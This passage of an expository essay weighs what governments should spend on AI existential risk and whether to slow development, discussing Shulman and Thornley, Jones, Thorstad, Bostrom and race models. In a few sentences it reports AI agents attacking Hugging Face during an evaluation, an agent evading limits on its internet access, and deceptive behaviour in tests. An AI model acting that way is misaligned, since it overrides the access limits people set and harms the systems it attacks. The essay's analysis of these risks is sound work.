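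*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) goes further and argues that cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply to ruin at all. It treats permanent harm as infinite, so any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. But this gives no guidance when every option carries some chance of ruin. Building advanced AI might destroy humanity, but so might a pandemic that advanced AI could have stopped. If both harms are infinite, multiplying each by its probability can't show which option is safer.

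### A $400 billion package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the standard method to nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates into a 17% risk over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

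Shulman and Thornley propose a set of precautions that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over the decade, and judge that these would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, the precautions would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and receives the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

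They chose these assumptions to be cautious. Under assumptions they consider better (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement. The package is also mainly about disease, with AI safety and governance accounting for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemise.

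On the same cautious figures, that $10 billion, taken separately, would pay for itself if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. If the risk from AI were only 0.1% over the decade, the money would have to remove about 1.5% of that risk. Even many people who think catastrophe unlikely could accept that well-chosen research would achieve this.

### Jones's estimate, and a problem with it

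The economist Charles Jones reaches much larger sums. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much of its income a society should spend on making it safer. In his model, the best amount satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

The share of income spent on safety is s, the risk of extinction is δ, and the effectiveness of spending is η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of a person's remaining life, as a multiple of annual consumption, is V. Jones puts V at about 180, because a life valued at $10 million is worth 180 times what the average American consumes in a year.

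In his baseline, he assumes a 1% risk that AI kills everyone in ten years' time. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending one year's entire GDP would remove a quarter of it. He gives no weight to future generations. The table shows how the best level of spending changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
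|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

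These results are hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, and in his baseline it cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. In the March 2025 draft, Jones appears to compare the benefit with one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts for ten. If he compared it with ten years of consumption, V would be 18.

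With the correction, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. Spending a year's GDP, or about $85,000 per person, would reduce the risk by 0.25 percentage points, a benefit worth $25,000 per person. Even the first dollar, which reduces the risk most, brings only about 40 cents of benefit. Spending would become worthwhile if the initial risk were above roughly 2.5%, or if each dollar reduced the risk by more than Jones assumes. In the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justifiable in most of his scenarios.

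He is still right that, by the usual standards, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. He suggests that this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year for two decades. But that would cost about $85,000 per person, so it would be worthwhile only if it eliminated most of the risk.

Jones disagrees with Shulman and Thornley mainly about how much money can achieve. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would cut the risk from AI by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to cut risk by at least 20 times as much, although their reduction is across three kinds of risk. They also argue that the first measures a government takes will be much more effective than later ones, because so little has been done. If so, a government could reasonably spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and still reject a programme costing a tenth of GDP.

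There is little evidence on how much it is worth paying to reduce the risk. Safety training has sharply reduced deceptive behaviour in tests, but nobody knows how much that lowers the risk of extinction. Some spending could even raise the risk, for example if research meant to make AI safer also made it more capable.

### What the world spends now

Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. They base this on Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. Anthropic didn't exist then, and no government had an AI safety institute, so spending in 2026 may be much higher. A current total would also depend on whether safety spending includes work such as training models to follow instructions, which makes them both safer and easier to sell.

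In January 2026 Jones said that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now", but gave no figure for current spending. Gilson (2026), who reported the remark, calculates that 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. If spending had grown to $3 billion, 30 times Shulman and Thornley's upper limit, it would still be about 1% of that. A gap this large suggests that cheap ways to reduce the risk remain, though it doesn't prove that funders would find them by spending more.

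### The argument from future generations

The calculations so far have counted almost only people who are already alive. Longtermism is the view that our actions today matter most for their effect on the very long-term future. Tarsney and Thomas observe in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) that recent defences of this view all appeal in some way to the future's "astronomical scale".

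In 2013 Bostrom assumed that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom considered this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. Ord makes a similar case in *The Precipice* and adds reasons that don't depend on the number of future people, such as what we owe to the generations before us.

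Shulman and Thornley think this argument would justify too much spending to guide a democracy. If a life is worth $10 million, Bostrom's 100 million lives would justify spending $1,000 trillion, many times the world's annual output, to reduce the risk by one in 100 million. A government that took the argument literally might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilization, and voters would soon remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to ask governments only for measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, plus any others that citizens are willing to fund for the sake of future people.

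The public may be more willing to pay for humanity's long-term survival than it seems. In one survey, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. If Americans paid an average of $5 each per year, they would raise $1.65 billion a year for projects such as refuges, which would save few people alive today but might allow humanity to recover from a catastrophe.

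### Thorstad on the arithmetic

David Thorstad, whose criticisms of the power-seeking argument appear above, also thinks longtermists greatly exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023), he accepts for the sake of argument that adding happy people makes the world better, and disputes only their calculations.

Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives assumes that humanity survives for ten million centuries. We would need to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long. Longtermists often put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, the expected number of future lives in Bostrom's example would fall from 10^16 to four billion.

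Thorstad also objects that these estimates are based on how many people the Earth could support, even though birth rates are falling almost everywhere. He cites a projection that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk would then save 200 to 300 lives in expectation instead of 100 million. The projection is very uncertain because it extends current trends over many centuries. It also excludes digital minds, which might be numerous after a transition to superintelligence.

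Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses a simple model to reach a more surprising conclusion. Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the risk of extinction in each century. A policy that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r. Survival is worth v / r, because humanity can expect to last longer when r is low. Multiplying the two gives

value of the policy = f × v

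Halving the risk is worth the same whether it starts at 20% or 2%, because a more dangerous world has less future to save. Reducing the risk is never worth more than one century of human life, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

Longtermists can avoid this result if the danger is temporary. The next table shows the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, depending on how long the dangerous period lasts and how high the risk is afterwards.

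| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united, but Thorstad replies that even a world government would have at most about 20 times as many citizens to protect as the largest countries do now, which would not increase its motivation enough. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that the main dangers come from new technology, which will keep advancing, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also send one towards it.

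However, *High risk, low reward* sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period. That possibility matters most here because Bostrom expects the risk to fall once a civilization has superintelligent help. If he is right, the danger could last only decades, and surviving it would be extremely valuable. Thorstad's conclusion would stand if superintelligence instead brought one new danger after another.

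Uncertainty about future risk also favours the longtermists. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, mentions that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and that Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high. Humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years at Stern's rate and 10,000 at a tenth of that rate. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect about 5,500 years. A constant risk of about 0.018% a year would give the same expectation, which is much closer to the lower rate than to Stern's.

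### Discounting

Economists usually give future benefits less weight the later they arrive. At a discount rate of 3% a year, saving a life a century from now is worth about a nineteenth as much as saving one today, and saving a life in 500 years is worth less than a millionth as much. Discounting at an ordinary rate therefore removes nearly all of the future value that the longtermist argument relies on.

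Part of the reason for discounting is that money invested today will be worth more later, and that people in the future will probably be richer and need it less. These reasons apply to money, but it is much harder to justify treating a person's life as less important because of when they live. Many philosophers reject doing so but accept a discount for the chance that future people will never exist.

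*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) shows that even this discount can discourage prevention. The more likely extinction is, the less sense it makes to invest in the distant future, including in protection against extinction. As in Thorstad's model, the effect is strongest when the danger will continue whatever we do. A policy that could remove most of the danger would also remove most of the reason for discounting.

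### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Some critics object to any argument that multiplies a minute probability by an enormous benefit. If the Milky Way could hold 10^36 future lives, as one estimate has it, a scheme with one chance in 10^20 of securing them would save 10^16 lives in expectation. By that reasoning, it would be better than one certain to save everyone alive today. But nobody can tell a real chance of one in 10^20 from an invented one, so anyone could win an argument by making up a large enough benefit, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

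The objection is strong against Bostrom's one-in-100-million example but much weaker against the general case for reducing AI risk, because few published estimates are that small. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project gave a median estimate of 0.12%. An individual policy may have only a small chance of preventing the catastrophe, but governments routinely pay to remove risks of one in 10,000. The $10 billion programme discussed above, with a break-even point of one in 65,000, is closer to an ordinary safety regulation than to Bostrom's example, although there are no accident records to check it against.

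### Which conclusions need future generations

| Conclusion | Does it depend on future generations? |
|---|---|
| Governments should pay for cheap measures against AI catastrophe | No |
| The United States should fund Shulman and Thornley's package | No, if it cuts the risk by at least 0.1 points |
| It should spend several per cent of GDP on AI safety | Probably, unless the risk is high or the spending very effective |
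| It should build refuges for survivors | Mostly |
| Existential risk should come before global health | Often |
| The present generation should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk | Yes |

The row on AI safety spending reflects the correction to Jones's calculation. Adding one future generation, as he counts it, raises the benefit of the first dollar spent from about 40 cents to $1.20, which is just enough to justify some spending.

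Global health charities set a high bar because some save lives very cheaply. Reducing a risk that would kill five billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives worldwide in expectation, so Shulman and Thornley's package would cost up to $80,000 per life. Thorstad cites an estimate that bed nets against malaria can save a life for $5,000. The package is a good use of money for a government that would otherwise pay $7 million to save a life on the roads. But for a donor who values everyone alive today equally, bed nets are better unless the package is much more effective than Shulman and Thornley assume.

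### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

In 2023 the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Critics who share this view fear that dramatic warnings draw attention away from biased decisions, disinformation and fake pornography, and that this suits the companies responsible. If they are right, the downsides of a policy to prevent extinction include both its financial cost and the present harms that go unaddressed because of it.

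Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain to test how such narratives affect public opinion. Some people read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI might cause. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

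The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants rated as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such effect.

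This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about discrimination or job losses. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far, though, in concluding that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments measured opinions after people had read a handful of headlines. They could not detect the effects of years of news coverage, and did not measure how legislators, regulators or charities divide their time and money. A minister might care just as much about biased hiring software as before and still give the only free place in the legislative timetable to a bill on superintelligence.

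Warnings of extinction may also be too ineffective to distract many people from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners worried about extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

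To find out whether concern about extinction distracts governments from other problems, researchers would have to compare budgets, hearings and staff before and after extinction became a political subject. These issues are likely to compete most for resources that governments can't quickly expand. A legislature can fund AI safety research without cutting its budget for enforcing discrimination law, but it has limited time for debate, and few officials understand AI well enough to regulate it.

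## Whether development should be slowed

Slowing the development of AI could give researchers longer to make advanced systems safe. It would also postpone any benefits from those systems. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. If superintelligence could prevent some of these deaths, people would also die because of a delay.

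### A break-even model

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, compares launching superintelligence now with waiting a year. Suppose that a share m of the people now alive would die during that year, and that safety work would reduce the risk of a fatal launch from p0 to p1. If a successful launch saves everyone still alive and a failed one kills everyone, waiting saves more of today's population when

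(1 − m) × (1 − p1) > 1 − p0

At 170,000 deaths a day, m, the share of the world's population that dies each year, is about 0.75%. If the risk of launching now is 10%, a year's delay must reduce it to about 9.3% to offset the deaths during that year.

| Risk of launching now | Fall needed to justify a year's delay | Share of the risk that must go |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 75% |
| 5% | 0.72 points | 14% |
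| 10% | 0.68 points | 7% |
| 20% | 0.60 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |

If the risk is already below 0.75%, a year's delay would lead to more deaths than it could prevent. By this reckoning, someone who shares the 0.12% estimate of the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics should oppose the delay. Someone who accepts the concerned group's 20% estimate should support it if a year of safety work would remove a thirtieth of the risk, but nobody has measured how much a year of that work achieves.

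Some of the model's assumptions favour speed. One is that superintelligence would immediately save everyone who would otherwise die, although new medicines take time to test and manufacture. If it saved only half of them in the first year, the fall in risk needed, starting from 10%, would be 0.34 percentage points. Other assumptions favour delay. The model leaves out improvements in the quality of life, as well as other dangers during the year, such as a war or a launch by a less careful rival.

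Individuals also have different interests. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying within a year, and would gain from the delay if it lowered the 10% risk by about 0.06 percentage points. A patient with a 10% chance of dying within the year would break even only if the delay removed the whole risk, but might still prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild.

If future generations count, a smaller fall in extinction risk is enough to justify a year's delay, because extinction would prevent their lives and the delay would not. If each future generation is as large as today's population and counts equally, the fall needed when the risk is 10% is 0.34 percentage points with one future generation and about 0.07 points with nine.

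Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) took this reasoning much further, showing that if possible future people count, even very long delays in technology can in theory be worthwhile when they lower existential risk. Suppose civilization could last a billion years. We would lose a billionth of that future by delaying a year and all of it by going extinct, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth about ten million years of delay. Thorstad's objection to assuming such enormous futures applies here too. If humanity can expect only another four centuries, the same cut is worth about four years of delay.

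### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people who are already alive. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, which some critics compare it to. The patient may die during the operation, but will soon die of the disease without it.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people more years on average as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

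These limits are less alarming than they sound, because few people judge a risk only by how many years of life they can expect to gain or lose. Bostrom himself notes that most people would refuse a coin toss that could either double their remaining lifespan or kill them. The limits also don't account for the option of waiting until the operation is safer.

His next model includes that option. Safety work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year, and people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. These are some of the best waiting times given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

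| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest. A short wait is enough if safety improves very quickly, and waiting achieves little if safety barely improves, unless the risk is extremely high.

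Several of these waits are probably too short. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to only 0.75% a year, because most people are young and will die later. Using 0.75% in his formula raises the best wait from eight months to about 11 years for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, and from zero to almost five years for a 10% risk. The true waits would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

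Bostrom tested a more elaborate model in which ordinary deaths nearly stopped before the launch. The best waiting times became longer, but not dramatically. He discounted future benefits at 3% a year and assumed that safety work achieves most in its first months.

### Why Bostrom prefers a late pause

That second assumption underlies his practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which is that developers should move quickly towards human-level AI and then be ready to pause before they deploy it widely. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they can examine the real system and use its abilities in their own work, so a pause of a few months or years at that stage might be more valuable than a longer one today. In some of his scenarios, speeding up the earlier stage is even the best option.

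A late pause is most useful if test results determine when it ends. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 10% risk of causing catastrophe has a 10% chance of failing each test. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but are poor at distinguishing between moderate levels of risk. If the risk stayed constant, a system with a 10% risk would pass five tests in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would do so 33% of the time.

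The advice to pause before deployment assumes that developers can safely keep a dangerous system in the laboratory. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so such a pause would not have prevented the attack. The pressure to release a system is also greatest once it works. If AI is already speeding up its own development by then, it could advance a great deal in a few months.

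The mathematician Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and that a judgement about the best timing overall would have to include considerations he left out. His numbers are therefore useful for answering people who assume delay does no harm, but they are a poor guide for anyone who cares about future generations.

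### How much risk greater wealth would justify

Bostrom's high limits come mainly from longer life. If AI only made people richer, the acceptable risk could be much smaller. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2024, imagines an AI that increases consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction for every year of use. It is worth using until

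value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

The right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side is about 6 in the United States, where a typical estimate values a year of life at $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left-hand side rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

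How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent by a number called gamma.

| Value of each doubling of consumption | Years of use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last doubling (gamma = 1) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| Half as much as the last (gamma = 2) | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the last (gamma = 3) | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

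Jones invented the risk figures, and the answer is very sensitive to them. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right-hand side is 5, and society should stop immediately in all three cases. With gamma at 2, even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is for the average American today, so a single gamble on it would be worth taking only if the chance of extinction were below one in seven.

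Jones makes an exception for AI that also reduces mortality. Lives saved can be compared directly with lives risked, and they lose value more slowly than extra consumption does, so large existential risks can become acceptable. His view is therefore closer to Bostrom's than it appears from their headline figures. The case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on whether superintelligence would greatly extend life, and on whether narrower medical AI could provide much of the same benefit more safely.

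In the simple version of Jones's model, waiting does not make AI safer. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds progress on safety during a pause. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden reported that pausing was the best choice for some parameter values.

### Why one developer finds it hard to slow down

Even if everyone would benefit from a delay, each developer may fear that a rival will use it to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI succeeds with probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

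Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose first that there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety, s, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

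s = μ / (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. Safety increases with μ because a team gains less from cutting corners when ability matters more.

The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a case where μ is 2, so dropping all precautions gives the same advantage as raising ability by half its full range.

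| Chance of disaster | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Every team knows all of them | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Two rivals are especially dangerous when they are closely matched and know it. When all capabilities are public, the leader knows how close the second team is, and must cut its own precautions until the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to overtake by cutting even more. If the gap in capability is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

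There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams gamble and the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak. When both enmity and the importance of capability are low, public information can be safer than private information.

The model leaves out laws, lawsuits and customers, all of which can punish a careless developer, and it includes only one winner and one disaster. Still, today's leading companies publish their models' test scores, so the race is closer to the model's public-information case than to its no-information case. Regulators therefore face a difficulty, because the independent assessments they need may also reveal to each company how close its rivals are. Hiding the results is a poor solution because, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, secrecy can prevent the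 trust that agreements require. They recommend reducing enmity and encouraging teams to merge.

In 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. According to Gulf News, the company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe. This argument may be correct, but every other developer can make it too, and if they all act on it, none will pause.

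### Racing to gain a safe lead

A developer or country that is far ahead can slow down without falling behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should therefore race to build a healthy lead over China and use part of it to work on safety during the intelligence explosion. He argued that it could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Bostrom also finds it relatively attractive for a leader to use up its lead by pausing, because this needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. But he says present leads amount to a few months and it is unclear who is ahead, so such a pause would be short.

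Rendall and colleagues reply that a race brings the dangers it is supposed to prevent. The United States might lose, or it might win but never use its lead for safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. Officials who fear defeat might also accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI, because they regard falling behind as worse.

A race could also start a war if one side believed the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this is likely now, because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and are reluctant to attack a nuclear-armed country. The danger would grow if one country's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could make a crisis there more dangerous.

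They question whether China is racing to superintelligence at all. They see no sign of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China does not openly talk or behave as if it were trying to get there first. The United States has also allowed the chip maker Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China under certain conditions. This is reasonable evidence against an all-out public contest, but not much evidence about secret programmes. China might also start racing if it became convinced that the United States was racing.

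Rendall and colleagues think cooperation on safety could succeed even if countries cannot agree to restrict AI. No government wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent it. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that stop people from using nuclear weapons without authorization.

### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

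In a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, technology employees asked Washington for a coordinated slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in September called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right".

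These proposals fit the race model, since a company loses less by slowing down if its rivals do the same. But outside evaluation helps only if someone is willing to stop when the evaluators find a problem.

Developers have shown they can pause work for short periods. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, after its two-week halt that month. The Press Trust of India reported that in September OpenAI announced a wider pause in training, testing and running its most capable models with access to tools, after an agent evaded limits on its internet access. Anthropic said in August that it had stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

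The companies made all these pauses in response to specific failures of control. The pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic version of the race model, in which competition leaves no room for caution. But each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and neither promised to wait for its rivals or for an outside judgement.

The Trump administration opposes restrictions that might make the United States lose its lead in AI. The president said he does not want restrictions on companies to mean that "all of a sudden we come in second to China", according to Gulf News. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues note. In September he suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat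 reported.

Zuckerberg's example shows that one company can delay a product with known faults without any agreement, but not that companies would hold back a product whose dangers were uncertain while their rivals released theirs. The administration's argument is stronger, because a slowdown in one country could let developers who take fewer precautions take the lead. But that argument applies only if one country slows down by itself. If China would accept a joint slowdown, the United States could slow down and keep its lead.

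### Whether to pause or prohibit

Other critics think slowing down is far too little. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that it "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". Miotti wants governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide while continuing to develop other AI for defence, science and business. Powerful countries would ban it at home and deter others from building it, using their control over advanced chips to check compliance.

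Miotti is right that time alone does not make AI safer. In the break-even model, a delay that leaves the risk unchanged only adds a year of ordinary deaths. But a slowdown can reduce the risk if researchers use the time well, so "nothing" is an overstatement. A prohibition makes more sense for people who think safety research will progress very slowly or that the risk is close to certain. Fewer people would die during a prohibition if narrower AI continued to improve medicine, as Miotti's exemption would allow.

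Both a pause and a ban could go wrong. Bostrom warns that development might move to secret programmes or less careful countries, and that an exemption for national security could shift it from companies to the military. If people pause too early and the pause seems to achieve nothing, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. The system used to enforce a pause or ban could also support a tyranny.

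If chip production continued during a pause on training, AI ability could jump suddenly when the pause ended. At the recent rate of doubling every seven months, the world would have more than three times as many AI chips after a year. Developers could then make much larger advances at once, with less experience of the systems in between. A limit on chips would reduce this danger, but it would also affect companies that use them for harmless purposes.

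Bostrom's last worry is that a temporary pause might never end, because whoever is in charge when it is due to expire could always find a reason to wait a little longer. He notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so a ban that never ended could itself be one. People who think that humanity could flourish without superintelligence would dispute that description and would have much less reason to want the ban to end.

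## How the prospect of superintelligence changes the aims of policy

People who disagree about slowing AI often disagree about politics too, and governments can't wait for them to settle both disputes. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom and colleagues look for advice that people with different politics could accept. They list twelve desiderata, or properties that a policy should have, other things being equal, and argue that each deserves more weight in a transition to superintelligence than it gets today. Their advice is for companies, investors and charities as well as states. They began the work in 2016 as *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* and revised it substantially in 2018.

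### A method that takes no side

Bostrom and colleagues ask how the special circumstances of the transition, Y, should change the weight X that a person now gives to some aim. They write the new weight as f_Y(X), and they do not defend any ideology. These changes form a vector field, which is a map with an arrow at every point, like a weather map that shows the wind. Each point is a political position, and its arrow shows which way the prospect of superintelligence should move someone who holds it.

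Their example is economic equality. They don't name particular ideologies, but suppose an egalitarian gives equality a weight of 50 out of 100 and a libertarian gives it 5 (the numbers are invented). Superintelligent AI could do nearly all work, so most income would go to the owners of capital. The egalitarian would have more reason to worry, because capital income is less evenly spread than wages. The libertarian might oppose redistribution because it discourages work and takes a large share of what people earn, but both objections weaken if machines do the work and a small tax is enough. If f adds 20 points to each weight, the weights become 70 and 25. The two people still differ by 45 points, but both give equality more weight than before.

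The function could take other forms. If it multiplied every weight by 1.4, the egalitarian would still reach 70, but the libertarian would reach only 7, and someone who gave equality no weight would stay at zero. The circumstances could also change what people mean by equality. Once everyone can afford a comfortable life, for instance, differences in power might matter more than differences in income.

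The method is useful only if the prospect of superintelligence changes many political positions in similar ways. If it had a different implication for every ideology, Bostrom and colleagues concede, the method would produce no more than a "lookup table". They also exclude advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. For example, the transition might give each country more reason to attack its rivals, but no country would benefit if they all did so.

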